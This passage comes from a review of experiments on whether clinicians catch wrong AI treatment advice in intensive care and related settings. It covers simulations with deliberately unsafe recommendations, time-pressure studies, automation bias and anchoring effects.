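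Suppose an old or missing value misleads both the clinician and the AI in 15% of cases. If each is right about 94% of the time in the other 85%, each has an overall accuracy of 80%. Both are then right in 75% of all cases and both wrong in 15%, so when they agree, they are right only 83% of the time. That is three percentage points better than the clinician alone, compared with 14 points if their errors were independent.

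When an AI agrees with clinicians, they may also stop looking for other causes too early. Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, describe how clinicians can settle on widened blood vessels as the cause of low blood pressure and overlook hidden fluid loss or fluid pressing on the heart. If the chart lists "septic shock" and includes no heart scan, a model will probably point to widened blood vessels too. A new measurement, an ultrasound scan or the nurse's account of the past hour is stronger confirmation than the model's agreement, because it can be right even when the chart is wrong.

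### What the scores leave out about the bedside

A retrospective score assumes that clinicians carry out every recommendation as written. In practice they follow some advice, adjust some and reject the rest, as Sivaraman and colleagues found when they showed this model's recommendations to physicians. The score therefore can't predict how well a clinician and the software would decide together. Murray and colleagues accept retrospective evaluation for generating hypotheses, but say it cannot replace prospective tests of safety and effectiveness.

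The score also doesn't account for when information and advice reach staff. A database can record a blood result under the time the sample was taken, even if staff saw it 40 minutes later, so a model may do well by using information that nobody would have had when the decision was made. The records don't show whether advice would arrive during a resuscitation, or how long someone would need to discover that it was based on an old lactate result.

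Habli and colleagues saw a dilemma in the AI Clinician that accuracy figures don't resolve. The software adds little if clinicians take the time to form their own opinion, but if they don't, they are accepting its advice blindly. Checking a few inputs falls between the two, but retrospective tests don't involve clinicians, so they cannot measure whether that check happens or how many errors it catches.

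## Simulations and case experiments with no imposed time limit

Researchers use mannequins and written cases to test whether clinicians catch bad advice, because giving them bad advice about real patients would be unsafe. The main intensive care studies also put no time pressure on physicians. Their results are probably closer to physicians' best performance than to their performance on a busy night.

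### The Imperial College simulation

The study closest to a bedside test took place in a simulation suite in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a mock ICU room with a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the nurse and gave only scripted answers. Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis.

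Physicians assessed each patient however they thought best, then stated the fluid and noradrenaline rates they would give for the coming hour. They also rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were already senior). The AI recommendation appeared on a screen only after they had done this. Physicians then said how far they agreed with it, stated their doses again and had another chance to ask for help. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Festor and colleagues added that last step because a physician can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

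The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, without using an AI. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for extreme over- or underdosing of fluid, noradrenaline or both. One unsafe recommendation was to increase vasopressor dramatically for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, to establish some trust. The researchers told physicians that the AI had done well on past records but had not been tested prospectively.

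| After the advice appeared | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid rate | 80 mL/h | 40 mL/h |
| Average change in noradrenaline, micrograms/kg/min | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Fixations on the AI screen (19 physicians) | 700 | 960 |

The abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, a higher figure because it includes physicians who would have let the dose through but wanted a senior opinion. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, physicians stopped about 63, referred another seven and let six through without asking for help. Counting the seven as caught assumes that a senior would have rejected the dose, which is likely with doses this extreme. But asking for help had no downside in the simulation, and no senior had to be free to answer. Physicians had also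 wanted help with 40% of patients before they saw any advice, so some of the seven referrals may have been about the patient rather than the recommendation.

Physicians with less than five years of ICU experience wanted a second opinion more often than more experienced physicians (70% against 28%). With those requests counted, both groups caught more than 90% of unsafe recommendations, but the junior physicians' result depends more on having somebody to ask.

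Stopping 29% of the safe recommendations was not necessarily a mistake, since nobody knows the ideal dose for these patients and the physicians' own first doses varied widely. Stopping safe recommendations would still take time in practice. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is unsafe, and physicians stop safe and unsafe advice at the rates in the simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Only 13% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. Physicians might also become less watchful than in the simulation, where a third of recommendations were unsafe.

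Some physicians who would have stopped an unsafe dose may still have moved towards it. Festor and colleagues calculated the weight of advice, which is how far physicians moved towards a recommendation as a share of their initial distance from it, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. Among the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data, final noradrenaline doses were on average 0.30 away from the unsafe recommendation and 0.04 away from the safe one. If the average changes in the table were all towards the advice, a rough calculation suggests that physicians moved about a fifth of the way in both cases (0.08 of an initial 0.38 for the unsafe recommendation and 0.01 of an initial 0.05 for the safe one).

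The shift of 0.08, a fifth of the way towards an extreme dose, was large. It was twice the average distance between one physician's first dose and the group's average. The physicians who changed their doses most tended to ask for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have corrected many of these doses. Even so, the percentage of unsafe recommendations that physicians stop does not measure how far the recommendations shift the doses they prescribe.

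With one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. The decision stayed the same in 95% of cases, but two junior physicians went from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. Although this part of the experiment was too small to estimate how often that would happen, it shows that a colleague at the bedside can also talk a physician out of a correct decision.

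Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of extreme doses may have made the stopping rate too high. A noradrenaline dose 20% above what the patient needs would be much harder to notice but could still cause harm over several hours. ICU physicians normally set a blood pressure target and leave the nurse to adjust the infusion, but in this study they chose the dose themselves, once per patient, and did not see its effect. The researchers had allowed about seven minutes per patient but did not enforce a limit, and the physicians had no other patients or work competing for their attention.

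### Why physicians did not look back at the chart

The physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked, but the equipment worked for only 19 of the 38. Six of those 19 were senior, compared with more than half of the whole group. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed these 19 in more detail in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*.

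Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with about 960 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 700 when it was safe. Even if each of the 260 extra fixations lasted only 135 milliseconds, the shortest average for any surface in the room, they would add up to about 35 seconds. But physicians did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient when the advice was unsafe. Festor and colleagues took this to mean that physicians were not going back to the clinical data to find out why the advice might be unsafe.

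The physicians probably did verify the advice, because each had already assessed the patient and chosen two doses before the recommendation appeared. They had apparently done so with some care. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, and these physicians blinked about half as often while looking at the clinical sources as at the AI display (12.0 and 23.7 times a minute). A physician who has just settled on 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline can see that 0.50 is far too much without rereading the chart. The high stopping rate suggests that most of them compared the advice with the patient from memory in this way. Eye movements, like access logs, can't show whether someone compared what they looked at with the advice.

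Checking from memory catches advice that differs from the physician's own plan, but misses an error that the plan shares, for example because both rely on the same old lactate result. This way of checking could also explain why physicians stopped some safe recommendations, since a reasonable dose can look wrong to someone who had planned a very different one. Festor and colleagues tested whether physicians with unusual first doses were more likely to let unsafe advice through. Those who missed the most unsafe recommendations started further from the average dose, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

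A better test would use an error that physicians can find only by looking again. For example, researchers could change the patient's blood pressure after the first assessment or base the recommendation on another patient's weight. In the Imperial experiment, the unsafe doses were extreme enough to stand out without a second look. The sample of 19 physicians could also have been too small for eye tracking to detect a modest increase in looks at the chart.

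The protocol ensured that physicians assessed the patient before they saw any advice. In a real unit, an alert or a suggested dose may arrive before the physician has reached the bedside. If the physician then places the order without looking at the chart, they have not checked the advice, because they have no remembered assessment to compare it with.

### Explanations that physicians rated highly

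Developers often add explanations to AI advice, hoping users will notice when the reasoning is wrong. The Imperial screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the model rated its choice than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three past cases that had most influenced the model.

Physicians did not clearly look at the AI's explanations more when the advice was unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues counted an average of 94 fixations on an explanation when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but their sample was too small to confirm a difference of that size. Almost all the extra attention to the AI screen went to the recommendation itself.

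Yet the physicians later rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average. Only the past cases got a low mark, 1.4. These ratings did not correlate with how much the physicians had looked at each explanation, so a hospital that surveys its staff about a new display could get enthusiastic answers about a feature they hardly use when the advice is wrong. Because all four explanations appeared together, the experiment can't show whether one of them would have helped on its own.

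### Six complex cases with imperfect advice

Sivaraman and colleagues used cases in which the right treatment was less obvious and errors in the advice were easier to miss. In late 2025 they recruited 228 US critical care physicians, about nine in ten of whom had more than five years of ICU experience. The physicians read cases online that were based on six real patients. For each case, they chose a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options that combined fluid or diuretics with vasopressors. The advice came from the sepsis model that had scored well on past records overall but less well in complex cases.

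Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without AI. A panel of five experienced ICU physicians had already rated all the treatment plans from 1 to 7 without seeing the model's output. A choice counted as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating for that patient.

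| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats differed significantly from no AI. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference, with a lead of nine percentage points over no AI (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). It produced significantly better decisions than the list of options to avoid. There is firmer evidence that physicians did not simply obey, because they chose well much more often than they would have by following every recommendation. But doing better than the recommendations is a modest achievement, since the same physicians also did so without any help.

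Physicians chose the plan that the model would have recommended in 8.0% of decisions without AI and in 26.8% when they saw the recommendation. The increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor, so some physicians probably adopted a bad plan that they would not have thought of on their own.

Other physicians changed the advice before using it. The researchers arranged the plans on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and looked at choices one step away from the recommendation. When the recommendation was poor, physicians made such choices in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without AI. When it was good, they did so in 21.3%, compared with 48.7% without AI, perhaps because they could tell there was less to correct. They often accepted the model's advice on fluid and changed the vasopressor.

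One patient was a previously healthy 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection. She had received a litre of fluid, but her blood pressure was 71/53, she had faint crackles in her lungs, and her creatinine and lactate results were still pending. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than those without AI to make the vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid. The model could not have recommended this, because none of its twelve possible actions was a conditional plan. The advice seems to have drawn physicians' attention to the vasopressor, and they worked out a more cautious way to use it.

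Sivaraman and colleagues added the analysis of neighbouring plans after collecting the data, to explain the main result. The rise from 25.5% to 38.8% was not significant on its own, although the contrast between good and poor advice was. Adapting poor advice also worked in these cases because the best plan was often only one step away. With the extreme doses in the Imperial simulation, moving partway towards the advice would usually have made the treatment worse.

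The two lists did not help protect physicians' own judgement, although they had seemed likely to because neither told physicians exactly what to do. Physicians who saw options to consider picked the listed plans more often, whether those plans were good or poor. When the model listed a good treatment as high-risk among the options to avoid, the share of physicians choosing the listed treatments fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. One physician was frustrated when the model presented opposing recommendations with similar confidence.

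A few comments suggest how a single recommendation might help. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case or reassess it, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One felt as though somebody were watching and judging the decision. Another 22 physicians wrote that context, such as fluid status and bedside assessments, would help them decide, but no display could supply that in a written case.

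The panel's ratings are a reasonable standard for cases like these, but they are still opinions. The experts' first ratings differed by more than three points for 28 of the 88 plans, which they then had to discuss. In at least one case, the best plan scored only 5 out of 7. Some physicians whom the study counted as choosing a worse plan may therefore have chosen one that was just as good for the patient. The results hardly changed when Sivaraman and colleagues also accepted any plan rated at least 6.

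Physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, less than half the time that German units reported spending on each patient during rounds. They set their own pace, had the relevant facts on one page, and did not need to examine anyone or find a missing result, so the short time does not mean they were rushed. Because the researchers never varied the time available, the experiment cannot show whether physicians would still adapt poor advice with only 30 seconds to decide.

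### What clinicians say while they decide

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had seen clinicians adjust AI advice in this way three years earlier. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, they asked 24 ICU clinicians from one US hospital system to think aloud while working through four sepsis cases. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician and chose moments when its advice differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

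Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three either followed a recommendation completely or rejected it, depending on how sure they were, and two accepted some part of it every time. The researchers described the other twelve as negotiating. They might accept the fluid but refuse the vasopressor, change the amount, or give one treatment first and wait an hour or two before starting the other. Seniority didn't predict which approach a clinician took, and both clinicians who always accepted some part were attending physicians.

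The clinicians were also more willing to accept a surprising recommendation when the patient looked stable than when the patient was getting worse. If that holds at the bedside, urgency could make some clinicians rely more on their own judgement, whereas the usual worry is that hurried people will accept whatever is on the screen. The study only suggests this possibility, because it had just 24 participants and they were in no hurry.

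Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but had little effect on whether they agreed with it. They chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time whichever version of the display they saw, compared with 33% when they could not see its advice. They also found the cases harder when explanations appeared. One physician had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in a central vein, but the chart of important inputs highlighted a kidney test. Guessing at the connection took extra effort that might be better spent on the patient during a busy shift.

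Eleven of the clinicians said they would collect more information at the bedside. They mentioned raising the patient's legs, scanning the heart with ultrasound or just seeing how ill the patient looked. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluid, "what I would do is walk into the room". These checks are sensible, but clinicians' stated intentions are weaker evidence than their behaviour when another patient is waiting.

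Some recommendations were easy to reject because no ICU clinician would order them. The model had learned to choose from fixed dose ranges, one of which was 75 mL of fluid over four hours. A participant compared it to "sprinkling water on her". Researchers can learn little from such advice about how well clinicians would catch a plausible mistake.

In a follow-up study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked at smaller pieces of information that an AI could offer instead of a complete treatment plan. They observed six ICU teams on rounds and then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while working through four complex cases. Depending on the display, trainees might see an unusual feature of the patient, a risk estimate, or how often other clinicians had chosen a treatment.

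One display flagged that a patient had a history of heart valve disease, but the case notes described a recent heart scan that showed no significant valve problem. Four of the five trainees who saw the flag spent extra time looking for other signs of heart trouble and decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six trainees who had no AI for this patient gave more than a litre. Unlike the explanations at Imperial, the flag pointed to a fact about the patient that the trainees could check. The researchers did not score the trainees' choices, so it is unknown whether more fluid was the better decision.

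Information about other clinicians' choices had a less reassuring effect. Several trainees reconsidered a plan when the display showed that few clinicians had chosen it. One was about to stop fluids and give a diuretic, but hesitated because "pretty much nobody did that". A plan's unpopularity may be a reason to recheck it, but it isn't evidence about the patient's lungs or kidneys. A trainee who changes the plan without rechecking it is relying on other clinicians' opinions, which are also unchecked.

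Disagreeing with the AI sometimes led trainees to better reasons for their decisions. One trainee rejected advice to give neither fluid nor vasopressors to a woman with liver failure who was making no urine. While explaining why, the trainee recognized that the patient might have kidney failure caused by the liver disease, which would call for a higher blood pressure. But only five or six trainees saw each display per case, too few to establish how often this happens. The trainees also wanted to form their own impression before seeing any flags, as the Imperial experiment had required.

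### Trials in which physicians followed wrong advice

Physicians outside intensive care have done worse with errors that were harder to recognise. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented diagnostic cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned one group to receive error-free answers and the other to receive answers with deliberately planted, clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and the group with planted mistakes scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

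GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less here because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* treats it as an open question whether trained physicians are still vulnerable to automation bias when using the model is voluntary, and the result suggests that they are. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial cannot show how much because it had no group of untrained physicians.

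Radiologists had shown a similar weakness earlier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, 12 of them wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

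The Imperial physicians may have done better because they had chosen their own doses first, and because the unsafe doses were extreme. The studies differ in too many other ways to separate these explanations. The 228 physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study did not have to record a plan before seeing the advice, and their choices were still much better than the recommendations. But they adopted poor recommendations more often than they would have matched them by chance, which fits the trials outside intensive care.

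A wrong recommendation can also persist because following it changes what physicians see afterwards. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary drug. A supposed AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians saw the result after each decision.

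The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the high label and 56% of those with the low label. At those rates, a physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and only about 14 of the other 30, because fewer of the others had received a useful drug. To discover that the labels were wrong, the physician would have to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients, and most did not. On a scale from 0 to 100, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50.

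In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2. They gave it to 78% of the patients with the high label, so they had only six or seven untreated patients in that group from whom to learn that it didn't work.

Vinas and colleagues had removed everything else a physician would normally use, such as the patient's history and any knowledge of the disease, so it was reasonable to trust the label at the start. The physicians might have doubted it sooner with a familiar drug. In intensive care, however, outcomes are even harder to learn from. A patient who recovers after an AI-recommended vasopressor has also had antibiotics, fluid and several days of other treatment, and the physician never sees how that patient would have done without the vasopressor. Clinicians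 who skip the check before treatment are therefore unlikely to discover an error in the recommendation from the patient's outcome.

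## Timed experiments: what changes when minutes or seconds are limited

To measure the effect of time pressure, an experiment must have participants make the same kind of decision with and without a time limit. The timed experiment closest to intensive care lacks the untimed condition, and the experiments that include it tested pathologists or members of the public. The most detailed record of whether people check advice comes from medical students who had no time limit.

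### Transfusion and surgery decisions in paediatric trauma

When a badly injured child reaches hospital, the team leader usually stands at the foot of the bed and listens as the ambulance crew describe how the injury happened and a doctor calls out examination findings. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) recreated this online for 35 clinicians from six US hospital systems: 20 in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. Each worked through 12 cases based on real patients. The spoken report lasted about 90 seconds on average, and clinicians had another 30 seconds after it ended, timed by an on-screen clock.

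The clinicians said whether each child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or any of three other emergency procedures. Mastrianni and colleagues analysed only the answers about transfusion and brain surgery, and chose cases in which the need for at least one of these was borderline. Two physicians read each child's chart to decide whether the child had needed blood. This avoids relying on a haemoglobin threshold, because a child's level may not fall below it early in a bleed. For brain surgery, an answer counted as correct if it matched what the surgeons had done.

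Three of the cases had no AI support. In another three, a display summarised the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal values. In the other six, the same display also gave one recommendation on blood and one on surgery after the report ended. No working AI produced these recommendations. The researchers set nine of each clinician's 12 recommendations to be correct and three to be wrong, and told the clinicians only that the system could occasionally make mistakes.

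One critical care physician had trouble viewing the videos, which left 34 clinicians and 816 decisions to analyse. About 56% of decisions were correct without AI and about 65% with recommendations. After adjustment for specialty, training and the difficulty of the decision, recommendations raised the odds of a correct answer by 80% (odds ratio 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone did not clearly improve the odds compared with no AI (1.26, 0.79 to 1.98). Neither kind of support slowed the clinicians.

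Many clinicians answered early. About half of all first answers came after the ambulance report and the first vital signs but before any examination findings. On the transfusion question, clinicians had given 44 of 408 first answers by the time they had heard how the child was hurt. They changed their first answer in only 11% of decisions. They ran out of time in just eight of the 816 decisions, so the time limit did not force them to answer this early. The format may have encouraged early answers, since clinicians could change an answer and no one had to act on it. But trauma leaders also train to commit early, and in a real resuscitation other people start acting on that decision.

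About a third of the recommendations (134 of 408) came too late to affect the decision, because the clinician had already submitted an answer and moved on. Clinicians who were still working on a decision when the recommendation appeared seldom changed their minds. Correct recommendations led them to fix 15 of 66 wrong answers, and wrong recommendations led them to abandon two of 31 right ones. In another 12 decisions, the clinician had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared, and six of the answers they then gave were wrong.

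Fifteen corrections in 408 decisions add less than four percentage points, which explains less than half of the overall benefit, a gap of about nine points between the recommendation cases and the cases without AI. Much of that gap existed before any recommendation was on the screen. Answers that clinicians settled on while the voice was still speaking were 64% correct in the recommendation cases and 55% correct in the summary-only cases, although the two displays were identical up to that point. The 64% is inflated because it excludes clinicians who later corrected a mistake, but by a rough calculation that explains only about two points. Chance, or differences between the cases that the analysis did not capture, may have contributed.

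Mastrianni and colleagues also found no detectable difference in accuracy between decisions made with right and wrong recommendations (p = 0.47), which suggests that clinicians did not benefit mainly by following the display's advice. The researchers think a conflicting recommendation often prompted clinicians to reconsider, and one emergency physician said that even wrong advice "forces me to stop and think". Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. A surgical resident expected to be more afraid of going against the AI with a real patient.

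Participants were less suspicious of the summary, which one called "pretty objective". But it showed only what the team had already measured and didn't indicate what was missing. A child whose blood pressure nobody had rechecked would look the same as one whose pressure was stable. In an earlier survey for the same project, only three of 19 physicians wanted the display to show how well the underlying model performed. People who expect to glance at a screen for a few seconds seem to want the answer and the patient's numbers, which give them little basis for judging whether to trust the answer.

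Every case had a time limit, so the study can't show whether, without one, clinicians would have waited for the examination or used the recommendations differently. It also tested clinicians one at a time, whereas a trauma leader would normally have colleagues who might object. The critical care physicians were right more often than the emergency physicians (odds ratio 2.22, 1.16 to 4.27), but the analysis included only four of them.

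### A ten-second limit in pathology

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did vary the time in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in microscope images. Laboratories need this figure before a genetic test because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. The experts judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

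The study used a real AI, which was accurate on roughly half the images and far off on many of the others. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum for one common kind of DNA sequencing. They then looked for cases in which an expert had been right alone but was wrong after seeing an incorrect estimate from the AI.

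| With AI advice | No time limit | Ten-second limit | Tested for significance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 | No |
| Average error in those cases, percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 | No |
| Weight of the AI's estimate in the final answer | 0.41 | 0.48 | Each weight, but not the difference |
| Reliance score | 0.48 | 0.54 | Yes, p = 0.017 |
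| Average error across all images, percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 | Yes, no significant effect of time |

The time limit made no difference to how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment, which was about 7% of assessments either way. This rate understates the risk when the advice is wrong, because the 280 assessments include images on which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Across the whole experiment, wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgments, while right advice corrected 29 wrong ones.

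Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the mistakes worse, since the average error in the overturned cases was 8.4 points larger with the countdown. This is only a description of 19 cases on each side, and the errors varied widely (standard deviations of 17.4 and 20.7). If the cases were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(17.4² / 19 + 20.7² / 19) ≈ 6.2 points

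which puts the 95% interval at roughly −4 to 21 points. The countdown may have made these errors much worse or had no effect on them.

The evidence that rushed experts leaned more on the AI is somewhat better. To estimate the weights, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each final answer from the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's. With the time limit, the AI's weight was higher (0.48 against 0.41) and the weight of the expert's own estimate was lower (0.50 against 0.57). But these figures come from two separate models, one for each condition, and the paper reports no test of the difference between them. The tested result uses a different score:

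reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

Unlike the weight of advice, this score always falls between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the expert moved toward the AI's estimate or away from it. Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and the expert's final estimate is 10%. The weight of advice is −0.5, which is negative because the expert moved away from the AI's estimate, but the reliance score is 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, as if the expert had partly followed the AI.

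The first and final estimates were also two weeks apart, so the measure of reliance includes ordinary inconsistency. An expert who looks at the same image twice rarely gives the same number, and probably varies more with ten seconds than with a minute. Some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 could therefore come from noisier estimates. The change is modest in any case. When the AI's estimate differs from the expert's by 20 points, an extra weight of 0.07 moves the final answer by 1.4 points.

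Greater reliance is not necessarily a mistake, either. Working alone, the experts were off by 13.6 points on average without the limit and 15.3 with it. The countdown does nothing to the AI's accuracy, so its advice becomes relatively more valuable. For two independent estimates with no systematic bias, the combination with the smallest expected error gives the advice a weight of

own error² / (own error² + advice error²)

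Suppose the AI is typically off by 13.6 points, as the experts were without a time limit. The best weight to give its estimate is then 0.50 without the limit and 15.3² / (15.3² + 13.6²) = 0.56 with it. That increase is about as large as the one Rosbach and colleagues measured, so the experts may have been sensibly allowing for being less accurate when rushed. Their average error with the AI and a countdown (12.2 points) was smaller than their error alone with no limit, although the AI round always came second, on images they had already seen.

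This defence holds only for the average image. The experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though by less than when it was better. Those with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so their confidence is a poor sign that they have checked its estimate.

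Time pressure may impair clinicians' own judgement more than it did these pathologists'. In *The PERFORM Study*, Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 obstetrics and gynaecology residents 60 multiple-choice cases, 20 of them with a time limit. The residents answered 73.2% of the untimed questions correctly and 49.6% of the timed ones. Eight language models also did worse on the timed questions (67.5% against 76.9%), which suggests these were harder. Adjusted for difficulty, the residents' timed score was 56.5%, still far below their untimed score. They never saw the models' answers, so the study does not show how they would have used them. But if accuracy falls similarly at the bedside, clinicians who are short of time have more to gain from good advice and are less able to recognise bad advice.

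### Advice before or after a first answer

Experiments with members of the public have larger samples and tighter control, but their results seem to conflict. Time pressure makes people follow an AI more in some experiments and less in others. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in when the advice appears.

People tend to stay close to the first answer they consider, which psychologists call anchoring. Moving away from it takes effort and time, so a rushed person may stay close to the AI's answer if they see it first. If they have already chosen their own answer, they may keep it and pay little attention to the AI's advice.

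Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) compared both arrangements in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, with 316 people, half the groups saw no timer. The other half saw one with a suggested time of a minute per alien, which put pressure on people but did not cut them off.

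| Advice | Bad advice followed, without → with timers | Accuracy score, without → with timers | Seconds per alien, without → with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 |
| Shown first | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 |
| Shown after the person's own answer | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 |

When the AI's answer came first, the timers made people more likely to follow inferior or wrong advice (p = 0.008). The increase was smaller when people had to answer for themselves first. People's accuracy hardly fell under the timers whether the advice came before or after their own answer, while people without any advice did much worse. Following the AI saved time and was usually right, so the harm was concentrated in the cases where the AI was wrong. A hospital that tested its software in the same way would miss this if it looked only at average accuracy.

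An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant increase in following bad advice that came first (51% without timers, 56% with them). Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If clinicians behave similarly, someone who comes to a stable patient straight from a resuscitation may still check recommendations as quickly as they did during it. The people who followed the most bad advice early in a session also tended to do so later, with or without timers.

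Two other experiments fit the anchoring explanation, as Mastrianni and colleagues describe them. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction of a student's performance at the start of the task, and people moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's advice only after people had given a first answer, and people with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. In both experiments, rushed people stayed closer to their starting point, which was the AI's prediction in the first and their own answer in the second.

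In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, both before and after seeing an AI's opinion on each one. In one condition, they earned a bonus only if they gave the right answer within 30 seconds. With the time limit, they were less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed, and their accuracy fell slightly. The loss was clearest when the AI also gave a fluent written explanation. Anchoring should have had the opposite effect, making workers hold on to their first answers, because they saw the advice only after answering.

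The workers' lack of skill probably explains this. People can barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones (about 55% correct, where guessing would give 50%), so the workers had little reason to keep their first answer. One wrote that they "just went with" the AI's decision on the timed reviews. An intensive care physician who has examined the patient and chosen a noradrenaline rate has a much better reason to keep it. A doctor in the first week of an ICU rotation, asked about an unfamiliar drug, may be more like the workers.

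Haduong and Smith's workers also spent only about 20 seconds on a timed review, although they had 30 and took about 30 when there was no limit. Feeling timed shortened their thinking more than the limit required. The trauma clinicians, who answered early and almost never ran out of time, may have reacted the same way. If so, a one-hour protocol deadline could weaken even checks that take two minutes.

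The clinical experiments mostly fit this pattern. The trauma clinicians usually had an answer before the recommendation appeared, and few of them changed it. The pathologists saw the AI's number beside the image from the start and gave it nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate. Both situations occur in intensive care. A sepsis alert may reach a physician who has not yet seen the patient, so the more likely error is accepting it without checking. A team that has already agreed on a plan is more likely to dismiss a dose recommendation, even if it reflects a change in kidney function that the team missed.

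### Whether prescribers opened the drug reference

These experiments recorded people's answers but not whether they checked anything. The clearest measurements of checking come from Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, in which faulty alerts led medical students to miss dangerous orders and withhold safe drugs. The software logged every drug reference the students opened and how long they viewed it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera analysed the logs from each student's six uninterrupted cases in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019).

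Even with no time limit, the students opened no reference in 35% of cases. Of the 120 students, 34 consulted a reference in every case and 11 never did.

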